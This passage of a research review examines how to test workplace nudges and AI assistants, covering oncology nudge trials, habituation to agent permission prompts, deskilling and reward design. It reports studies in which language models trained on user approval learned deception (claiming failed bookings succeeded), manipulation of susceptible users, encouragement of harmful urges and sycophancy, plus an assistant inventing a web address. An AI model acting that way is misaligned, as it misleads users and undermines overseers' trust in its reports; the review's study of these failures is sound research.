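Neither addition helped on its own. The two together seemed to help, perhaps because both people have to be willing to talk, but the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Takvorian and colleagues also split their statistical model at 50 days because the groups had diverged in that period. Basing the analysis on the results makes a borderline finding less convincing.

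The trials suggest that the patient list and the texts produced most of the effect. Clinicians had peer comparisons both before and during the first trial, and adding them to the texts in 2024 had no effect by itself. But no trial compared the texts alone with no nudge, so their separate effect is unclear. The benefit of machine learning is also unclear, because no trial compared the algorithm's list with a simpler one, such as all patients whose cancer has spread. The trials support using machine learning to choose when to nudge a professional, but they hardly test a user model, because the algorithm made predictions about patients rather than clinicians' habits.

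A nudge can also affect how clinicians treat patients it does not target. In the 40-week data, documented conversations with patients whom the algorithm had not flagged rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of appointments. If the researchers had randomised by patient and used patients for whom the same clinician received no prompt as the comparison, they would have missed part of the effect.

Randomising by appointment, however, would have balanced the time of day between groups. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology* (Kolla, Chen and Parikh, 2023) reports that, in the same trial, documented conversations fell from 2.1% to 1.5% of appointments over the morning and from 1.2% to 0.9% over the afternoon. Clinicians may have been tired or running late, though sicker patients may also have had earlier appointments. Either way, a test of workplace nudges should record when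 each nudge arrived.

### More notes or better care

All three papers count notes in the medical record as a proxy for good conversations. A conversation counted only if the clinician used a particular template. Notes of any kind about future care also rose in the first trial, from 5.8% to 17.5% of appointments with high-risk patients, so the increase was not mainly due to clinicians switching to the template from other kinds of note. But clinicians may still have started writing down conversations they were already having.

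The 40-week follow-up also measured treatment near the end of life. The share of patients who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, when it rarely helps, was 10.4% without the nudges and 7.5% with them. The adjusted difference was statistically significant, but the comparison group included only 24 such patients, and the unadjusted difference could easily be due to chance. The reduction was not significant among patients the algorithm had flagged. The nudges did not measurably change intensive care admissions, deaths in hospital, hospice enrollment or length of hospice stay.

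In the 2024 trial, the extra nudges did not significantly change palliative care referrals or aggressive treatment near death. Takvorian and colleagues enrolled fewer patients than they had planned, so they could have missed a modest effect.

*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of nudging clinicians to discuss patients' goals. Across the studies that could be combined, the nudges multiplied the odds of a documented discussion by 3.3. The figure was 2.2 in randomised trials and 4.1 in studies that compared the periods before and after a nudge. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if other changes inflated the before-and-after results. Referrals to palliative care rose in only 5 of the 19 studies that measured them, and none of five studies found a change in the length of hospital stays. Both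 studies that assessed the quality of communication found an improvement.

None of the Penn trials measured whether patients felt better informed or less distressed. An earlier trial cited by Manz and colleagues found that giving clinicians a guide to these conversations reduced patients' anxiety and depression. A hurried conversation prompted by a text message might not have the same benefit.

### How large an effect to expect

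The results from Penn are unusually large. The best-known estimate of how well nudges work in general comes from a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of studies) by Mertens and colleagues. It covered 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

Publication bias inflates that average, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data with methods that estimate how many unimpressive results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise result from each study, it was 0.11.

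The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because the corrected data didn't settle whether the average effect was zero. They found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information, and moderate evidence against one for nudges that help people follow through, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. Effects also varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero.

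*Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a newer synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations. One correction for bias barely changed this estimate, but another reduced it to nearly zero.

Another approach is to find trials whose results were available whether or not they were impressive. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of academic studies. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

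Small samples and selective publication together inflate results. Suppose a nudge really raises a rate from 17.5% to 18.9%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. Researchers who expect a gain of 8.7 points might recruit 350 people per group. They would then have only about an 8% chance of a significant result, and a result in the nudge's favour would be significant only if the observed gain were at least 5.7 points, four times the true effect. If journals publish only the significant results, every published gain will be at least that large. Detecting the real effect would take about 12,000 people per group.

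The 1.4-point figure won't hold for every nudge. DellaVigna and Linos left changes to defaults out of their sample, and these often have larger effects. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the academic average combines results that are not comparable. Most government nudges also reach members of the public once or a few times, while Penn's clinicians got weekly prompts about a task they were trained to do but rarely did. Even so, a company planning a test of reminders should make it large enough to detect a gain of one or two points, and should check any vendor's claim of a ten-point gain.

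### How long the effect lasts

A nudge can lose its effect while people are still receiving it or after it stops. To test for the first, researchers continue the nudge and track whether the gap between the nudged group and the comparison group shrinks. To test for the second, they remove the nudge and keep tracking the gap.

In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge over four weeks. They used software to make videos showing each participant's face on a fitter person doing exercises. Participants watched a video before doing as many crunches as they could and before holding a wall-sit (sitting against a wall without a chair) for as long as possible. A comparison group did the same exercises without videos.

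The first study had 28 people and lasted a week. It included a third group, who heard encouragement in a clone of their own voice. The voice had no reliable effect. The videos helped with crunches but not clearly with wall-sits. The second study had 31 people, 18 of them from the first, and lasted four weeks. In the final week, the video group's gains since the first day were about 30 percentage points larger than the comparison group's on both exercises.

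The video group's improvement slowed after about two weeks, and from then on the two groups improved at a similar rate. The video group's interest in the exercises peaked at the end of the first week, and some of its members later complained that the videos were repetitive. He and colleagues think that people got used to the videos but had already adopted the goal of becoming fitter.

Strength could also explain the lasting gap, since someone who trains harder for two weeks is stronger in the third. A developer who upgrades ten components gains nothing similar that makes the eleventh easier, and she may stop reading the warnings, much as people learn to approve frequent permission requests without looking. The study was also small, with only 15 people left at the end. Its use of a comparison group is still useful for workplace tests. That group improved substantially through practice alone,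 so a chart of only the nudged group's progress would have overstated the videos' effect.

Zimmermann and Renaud (2020), in *The Nudge Puzzle*, tested what happens when a nudge goes away. They asked 450 people online to make four hypothetical security decisions: choosing a public Wi-Fi network, a cloud storage service and a password, and deciding whether to encrypt a phone. For each decision, people saw a nudge, information about security, both, or neither.

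For Wi-Fi, the nudge put secure networks at the top of the list, and the information labelled each one secure or insecure. Without either, 23% of people chose a secure network. The reordered list raised this to 84%, the labels to 77%, and both together to 91%. For phone encryption, the researchers ticked the "yes" box in advance and explained the benefits. The share who chose encryption rose from 72% with neither to 84% with the ticked box and 90% with both. Adding information also strengthened the password nudge but made no significant difference to the cloud service nudge, a "most popular" banner. An assistant can therefore explain why it favours an option without necessarily losing influence. However, the information described the options and did not tell people that someone had reordered a list or ticked a box to influence them.

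Two weeks later, 330 of the participants made the same kinds of decision with no nudges or added information. Among those who had first seen both a nudge and information about Wi-Fi, 36% chose a secure network, about the same as the 37% of those who had seen neither. The groups also showed no lasting difference in their choices about passwords and phone encryption. People had followed the nudges without learning to make the secure choice themselves. The participants saw each nudge only once, so the study provides little evidence about whether months of repeated nudges would have a lasting effect.

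Nudges may have more lasting effects when people receive them for longer. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites evidence that when households stop receiving repeated reports on their energy use, the savings shrink by only 10% to 20% a year. Some of those savings may come from lasting habits. A company that hopes its nudges will teach developers something should therefore switch the nudges off for a while and check whether the effects last.

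### A test plan for the developer's warnings

Suppose the payment developer's company has 300 developers who together receive 3,000 routine warnings about outdated components a month. Without a nudge, they safely upgrade 10% of the components within two weeks. The company could test its assistant as follows:

1. **Choose the outcome in advance.** Count components that are running a safe version two weeks after the warning, using the live system and not clicks. Also count failed releases and the time developers spend on upgrades, in case the nudges cause hasty work.
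2. **Protect the critical warnings.** Leave them out of the test. Routine warnings without a nudge should still appear in the usual list.
3. **Find the best single nudge.** For each routine warning, choose at random between no nudge, a reminder after the next commit, a short explanation and a preselected upgrade. At 3,900 warnings for each option, this takes a little over five months.
4. **Test the personalisation.** Give 40% of new warnings the best single nudge, 40% a personalised one, 10% a random one and 10% none. If the best single nudge achieves 12%, the company needs about four months to detect a further gain of 2 points from personalisation. It will not be able to detect a gain of half a point.
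5. **Watch for fading.** Keep 10% of warnings without a nudge for the following year. This is enough to detect an average gain of about 1.5 points over the whole year, but only about 3 points in any one quarter, so a slow decline could go unnoticed.
6. **Switch the nudges off.** At the end of the year, stop them for a random half of the teams for two months and compare their upgrades with those of the other half. With so few teams, only a large drop would be visible.

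Before step 4, the company should also decide how much extra benefit would justify keeping a record of each developer's habits. If the personalised nudges provide less than that, it can send everyone the best single nudge and delete the records.

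## Checking what happens to professionals' vigilance and skill

The company's test could show a clear rise in upgrades while its developers check them less carefully. An upgrade can be a mistake, for instance if the new version breaks the payment system or comes from an attacker who has taken over the package. A developer who approves such an upgrade may have stopped reading the prompts, trusted the assistant over other evidence, or lost the ability to assess a component herself. The company can't distinguish these causes by the acceptance rate alone, so it needs other measurements.

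### Four side effects and how to detect them

| Side effect | What it is | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A weakening response to a prompt or warning that someone sees repeatedly | Plant the same kind of bad request early and late in a run of prompts, and compare how often people stop it |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing other evidence | Give people the same cases with a right suggestion, a wrong one or none, and record which evidence they open |
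| Overreliance | Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong and the person could have caught the error | Count how many known, catchable errors people accept |
| Deskilling | Loss of an ability because a tool has taken over its exercise | Test people without the tool before and after months of use, alongside others who never used it |

Automation bias, which is easily confused with overreliance, concerns how someone decides, so it can occur even when the suggestion is right and no harm follows. Overreliance concerns the result, and someone can over-rely even after reading everything on the screen, by misjudging it. If developers classify 80% of cases correctly on their own but only 55% when the assistant suggests the wrong answer, the wrong suggestions have misled them in a quarter of cases. Checking what they opened then helps show whether they ignored the other evidence or misread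 it.

A company can judge which errors a person could have caught by asking colleagues to check the same suggestions with the same information and enough time. If none of them spots a particular error, telling developers to be more careful will not help, and the company needs another safeguard.

### Approving requests by habit

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and a developer may see dozens of these requests in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Attentive users would also approve 97% if only 3% of the requests deserved refusal, so this figure alone does not show carelessness.

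The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work with the agent in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

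Habituation could explain the decline, but so could tiredness. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. If it did not, the late dangerous requests may have gone mostly to testers who got through more requests because they approved everything quickly. A company could separate these explanations by randomising when the dangerous request appears and changing the look of some late requests. A new look should restore attention more in people who have got used to the old one than in people who are tired.

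Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, which now replaces most permission requests with an automated check by default. It therefore had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no code of their own to protect. Developers might be more careful with a live payment system, or less careful because they have seen thousands of these requests.

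Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while they have little reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder. To compare vigilance, Anthropic would have to plant the same danger in both plans and permission requests.

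### Reviewing code that the assistant wrote

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people access to Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model, and had 14 others work without it. Those with access wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks but were more likely to believe their code was secure, an early warning about overconfidence. Most participants were students, and Codex is now several generations old. The professionals whom Mousavi and colleagues later tested did badly on security both with and without Copilot, but no worse with it.

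*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines when developers think about security. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could add a feature for updating user profiles, set up a new project, or fix a fault that mixed up different people's uploaded files. Each task had security risks, but the instructions did not mention security.

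Bappy and colleagues conclude that the engineers' security thinking had moved from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide how the program will know whose profile to change. When an assistant writes the feature, the code already contains that decision, and the engineer has to notice that a decision was made.

Only two of the 14 caught a security flaw that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the generated code identified users by a number in their own request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different number. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned of a way to overload the service. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

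The paper is inconsistent about how many of the 14 engineers left security out of their first requests to the assistant. The count is all 14 in the abstract and one part of the results, but 12 in a later passage. Either way, nearly all of them omitted it, even though they had just discussed security in an interview. Some had named the relevant type of flaw minutes earlier, so ignorance cannot fully explain the omission.

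Years of experience did not predict who would catch a flaw, but with only two successes, any pattern would have been hard to detect. The study also had no group working without AI, so the claim that security thinking has moved relies largely on the engineers' memories of their earlier work. One engineer said he was satisfied with the code for the purposes of the research but would not have been in his job. The sessions are better evidence of overreliance than of deskilling, because nobody tested whether the engineers could still write secure code unaided.

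### Finding polyps after working with AI

Scientific American reported in 2026 that, in a survey of American health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying on AI would make them lose their skills. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling.

That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before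 the tool arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

The same 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier patients and in 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Automation bias cannot explain the drop, because no AI was making suggestions during these examinations.

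Something other than AI may have caused the drop, since the study had no comparison centres without AI. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture. Regression to the mean may also explain the drop, because an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall.

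Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI. That is also below the 28.4% they achieved before the tool arrived, although the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors' own detection had fallen by more than AI raised it, or something else was lowering detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that it would make AI look more effective than it is in trials that compare AI days with AI-free days.

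Even if the tool did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and were still doing almost half of their examinations unaided, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to help. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest this when they describe doctors becoming less motivated and less focused.

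A later trial in Norway tested what happens when doctors stop using the tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
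|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the experts did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop was a temporary effect that fades once doctors stop expecting help.

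The Norwegian trial had no group without AI either, and the less experienced doctors took well over a year to go through the three phases, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some loss of skill. The margin of error is also wide enough that the experienced doctors' figure could have fallen from 28% to about 23%. Even so, the trial makes it less likely that a few months with such a tool permanently harms a doctor's visual judgment.

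Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation" in a letter responding to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to others, such as making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

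### When the assistant suits its user

None of these studies involved an assistant that learns its user's habits. They concern AI tools in general, and a personalised assistant might have stronger or weaker effects. The next section covers an experiment on personalisation, but it lasted five days, which is too short to detect lost skill.

The closest evidence from daily work comes from security analysts who adjusted an assistant to suit themselves. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*) built the assistant for a university's security team, where two of the researchers had worked as analysts. It investigates an alert by searching the team's records and outside databases, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation, and the analyst decides what to file. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves.

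The analysts kept some or all of the draft's text for 91% of the alerts, but kept its verdict for only 67% and its recommendation for 69%. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts did not trust the assistant blindly. In one case the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst caught the error by asking where the address came from.

However, the disagreements ran almost entirely in one direction. The analysts often downgraded an alert to harmless when the assistant had called it malicious or uncertain, but by the paper's counts they agreed all 38 times it called an alert harmless. Wrongly calling an alert harmless is the more dangerous mistake because it ends the investigation of a real attack. All 38 verdicts may have been right, but nobody rechecked them independently, so the study cannot show whether the analysts would have noticed a missed attack.

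Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions, for example to change the order of its searches or the layout of its reports. When they used their own instructions, a typical final report scored 98.2% for similarity to the assistant's draft, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. Reports written from scratch still scored around 50%, because they shared names and addresses with the draft. Banstola and colleagues associate the adjustments with greater trust and productivity.

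The higher score may be harmless, because a draft that follows an analyst's own routine needs less editing. But analysts may also check a draft less carefully when it looks like their own work, which would raise the score too. The analysts who chose to write instructions may also have liked the assistant more from the start. A fair test would be to plant the same factual errors in drafts produced under both sets of instructions and compare how many the analysts caught.

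The study did not measure unaided skill. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets [alerts] without the Companion [the assistant]". The analyst also said that it left more time to go deeper into each case, which would be a useful reallocation of skill. Most of the team's analysts were students who had come partly to learn the job. The managers gave the assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience, so its users had already learned to work without it. Newcomers who start with the assistant have no such skill to lose, so a before-and-after test would not show whether they had failed to develop it. To find out, the team would have to compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage.

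### How a better assistant can let more errors through

Improving an assistant does not always make the work safer. The number of errors that get past review is

errors passed = suggestions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, 5% of them wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they miss 20 of the 50. If the vendor then halves the error rate, but reviewers have come to trust the assistant and catch only 10% of the errors, they miss 22.5 of the 25 on average, more than before.

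With the lower error rate, reviewers need to catch at least 20% of the errors for the company to be no worse off. If they stopped checking entirely, the error rate would have to fall to 2% to keep the number of errors that get through at 20. Even a catch rate of 10% lies between the rates that Anthropic's testers achieved early and late in a session.

An assistant that learns from its user can lower the catch rate even if she stays just as alert. Of the original 50 errors, 30 were of kinds that reviewers notice and 20 were of kinds they miss. Each time a reviewer rejects a suggestion, the assistant learns to avoid that kind of error, but it gets no such signal about errors that nobody notices. If it eliminates 25 of the 30 noticeable errors, reviewers catch only five of the 25 that remain.

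| | Errors made | Errors caught | Catch rate | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 |
| Half the errors, careless reviewers | 25 | 2.5 | 10% | 22.5 |
| Half the errors, equally careful reviewers | 25 | 5 | 20% | 20 |

In the last row, the assistant's error rate has halved and its users reject far fewer suggestions, but the company is no safer. An auditor who saw only the falling catch rate would wrongly blame the reviewers.

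To tell these cases apart, the company can plant a fixed set of known errors at intervals and see whether people catch fewer of them over time. It should do this on a test copy of the system or, like Anthropic, change only the displayed text, and it should tell staff in advance that such tests happen. Twenty planted errors are too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. If she catches 12, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But planting two errors for each of the company's 300 developers would measure the team's average catch rate to within about 4 percentage points.

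### Asking less often

If repeated prompts make people less attentive, a company can show fewer of them. Secure defaults make some prompts unnecessary, since nobody has to approve encryption that is already on. Too many prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

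Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many requests. Someone also has to decide which actions can go ahead without a prompt, and no one reviews an action that is wrongly exempted. The company should therefore count harmful actions across all the agent's work, not just among the actions people are still asked to approve.

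### Adjusting prompts to the person's trust

Another approach is to warn people only when they seem to trust the assistant too much. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that attempts this. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for how much the person trusts the chatbot and one for how trustworthy the chatbot is. The trust score depends mainly on whether the person accepts the chatbot's answers, and partly on the person's ratings. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set margin, the screen shows a reminder to verify the output carefully. If trust falls short by more than that margin, the screen shows a message that the person can rely on the system.

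Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 recorded steps. On 26 steps, people appeared to trust the chatbot too much and saw only the warning, and their trust score stayed the same on 21 of these. The chatbot could also receive hidden instructions to correct its answer or explain more. When these instructions accompanied either kind of warning, trust usually changed, but it rose on 14 steps and fell on only five.

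A hidden operator both chose when to send these instructions and judged how trustworthy the chatbot was, so we cannot tell from the results what caused the changes. The results do reveal problems with the design. The chatbot's starting trustworthiness score of 0.925 came from a general knowledge test, not from the task, so all 15 people began in the "too little trust" category. There, the system encourages people to rely on the chatbot before it has done any work for them.

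The software calculated a margin for each person, but the margins were the same for everyone doing the same type of task. With those margins, the system would have intervened on 103 of the 144 steps, often enough for people to become habituated to the warnings. The system also measured trust rather than accuracy, and someone can rate an assistant lower without catching any more of its mistakes. It would be sounder to base the warnings on whether people catch planted errors, though each person's results would take a long time to become reliable.

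### Requiring a judgement first

People may check more carefully if they have to think before they can accept a suggestion. The assistant could ask an analyst for a verdict before it reveals its own, or ask a developer what would go wrong if the upgrade failed. Budzyń and colleagues mention such techniques, known as cognitive forcing, as a possible way to counter overreliance, but did not test any. In the study by Bappy and colleagues, one of the two engineers who caught a flaw did so by voluntarily asking such a question.

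The main drawback is the time required. Suppose that, in the worked example with 25 errors and a 10% catch rate, a 30-second question before each of the 1,000 suggestions raised the catch rate to 40%. Reviewers would spend more than eight hours to catch 7.5 more errors, or over an hour for each. If the company asked the question only before the 100 riskiest suggestions, and these contained ten of the errors, reviewers would spend 50 minutes to catch three more, or about 17 minutes for each.

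People can get used to these questions too, and type "fine" into the box every time. A verdict given before the assistant shows its suggestion is harder to fake, because the assistant can compare it with the final decision. This comparison also measures automation bias over time. If analysts often abandon a correct verdict after seeing a wrong suggestion, the assistant is misleading them.

### Practising without the assistant

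Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. The proposal is sensible, but nobody in the exchange of letters had tested it. The Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the tool caused the decline, alternating between aided and unaided examinations was not enough on its own to prevent it.

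Feedback might make unaided practice more effective, since a doctor who misses an adenoma on an AI-free day usually never finds out. The payment developer could review ten component warnings a month by hand, on a test copy, and then compare her answers with a security specialist's. To learn whether this practice works, the company could randomly assign half its teams to it and test everyone unaided after six months. The test should cover the skills developers would need if the assistant failed or misled them, such as recognising a dangerous upgrade, but can leave out skills the company is content to lose.

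## Checking whether the assistant is changing what its users want

A test without the assistant would show whether the payment developer can still judge a component, but not whether she still wants to. After a year, she may still be able to compare three packages but no longer see the point. Some changes in what she wants are welcome, since the company bought the assistant partly to make her care more about outdated components. Others happen only because they raise the metric that the assistant's designers chose to reward, and those will look like progress on the usual charts.

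### Rewarding acceptance

Suppose the assistant can choose between two nudges for routine warnings. Nudge A is a button that installs the newest version of a component in one click. Nudge B lists what the new version would change and prompts the developer to pick a version. Developers accept A 45% of the time, and the upgrade is right in 60% of those cases. They accept B 31% of the time, but the upgrade is right in 95% of those cases.

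| Per 100 uses | Accepted | Right upgrades | Wrong upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge A | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| Nudge B | 31 | about 29 | about 2 |

B also leads to more right upgrades, so it would be the better nudge even if wrong upgrades did no harm. A contextual bandit that counts acceptances will still choose A, because A gets 45 acceptances and B gets 31.

It will also settle on A quickly. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 185 uses of each nudge are enough to show that developers accept A more often. Showing that B leads to more right upgrades takes about 5,300 uses of each, because 27 and 29 are so close. The gap in wrong upgrades is much larger, so about 50 uses of each are enough to show it. A designer with little time for checking should therefore count the harm that follows an acceptance.

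The designer could also subtract a point whenever a developer reverses a wrong upgrade. If developers reversed every wrong upgrade, A would score 27 and B about 29. But A would stay ahead unless they reversed at least 85% of them. If they reversed only a fifth, the designer would have to subtract about 4.3 points per reversal before the assistant chose B.

A user may also accept more of an assistant's suggestions because she has become easier to predict. Suppose the developer chooses among three packages for sending emails, depending on what each service needs, and uses the first for half of her services. An assistant that always suggests the first package matches her choice half the time. If she gradually starts using it for 80% of her services because it is always on the screen, her acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%. She has changed her habits to match the suggestion, but the higher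 rate makes it look as if the assistant has learned her needs.

A bandit algorithm that counts only the response to each suggestion can cause users' preferences to drift as a side effect, without anyone planning it. Training a system to maximise acceptances over a whole month directly rewards it for causing this drift, because a suggestion that narrows a user's habits today makes tomorrow's suggestions easier to get right. Optimising over a longer period therefore makes the drift worse unless the designers also change what they count, even though it usually corrects short-sighted design. The drift adds to the problem of inconsistent preferences, which are hard to infer from clicks even when they stay the same.

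### Training on users' approval

An early demonstration of where such rewards can lead came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests, and retrained it in rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers used four settings:

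- Users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. It learned to encourage the urges.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they could not see it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
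- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree with even extreme ones.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and to encourage harmful behaviour mainly when talking to them.

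Averages hide this kind of targeting. In a company with 300 developers, 2% is six people, and an auditor testing the assistant with 50 randomly chosen user models would have more than a one in three chance of including none of them. It is better to write the user models deliberately. For example, the auditor can describe one developer who checks everything and another who does whatever the assistant suggests, give the assistant the same warning for both, and compare the results.

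Williams and colleagues found that mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation behind. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

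The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they call the feedback in the smoking example unrealistic. They also had a language model write the hints about who was gullible, which may have made those users easier to spot than real ones. The model they trained is tiny by today's standards. Williams and colleagues argue that the imperfect feedback is the cause, not the model or the training method. A second training method gave similar results in preliminary runs.

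The booking example is the most relevant to professional work because it does not depend on gullible users. Even careful users can't give accurate feedback on a failure they can't see. A coding assistant that reports a finished upgrade may get a thumbs-up long before anyone discovers that the upgrade failed. Cursor's Tab, which the company retrains on accepted and rejected edits, at least shows developers each edit before they decide.

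Researchers have since tested a related kind of training on real people. In three experiments described in *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and academic colleagues had more than 76,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training on examples of persuasive conversations made a small model at least as persuasive as much larger ones, but its claims became less accurate. AISI does not conclude that false claims persuade better, since a model that makes more claims may run out of solid facts. The results only partly support Williams and colleagues, because the training aimed at persuasion rather than approval. But in both studies, the quality of the advice fell as the models improved on the measure their designers rewarded.

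### When the assistant agrees with its user

If users reward agreement, an assistant might push them further in whatever direction they already lean. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this on about 1,500 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and estimating a tax bill. Each person faced ten of the decisions and said which way they were leaning on each. They then either decided at once or first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. In some chats, the chatbot had extra instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

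To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments and had another language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. Without the extra instructions, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. It also agreed with people and flattered them in all 30 tasks.

Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after chatting. The gap between their choices was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted a wider gap.

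The most likely explanation is that people learned something from the chatbot despite its slant. About 38% of its arguments went against their leaning, and the gap shrank more in conversations with more opposing arguments and more facts. On tasks with a correct answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among the rest. Newcomers to an assistant may therefore need more protection from its flattery.

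The extra instructions doubled the chatbot's bias, from 29 points to 59. The gap then shrank less, but it did not become measurably wider than with no chat. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, which fits poorly with the idea that users' ratings will make assistants ever more flattering. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. However, average ratings are a poor guide to a susceptible 2%, and people preferred the ordinary chatbot, which was already quite biased.

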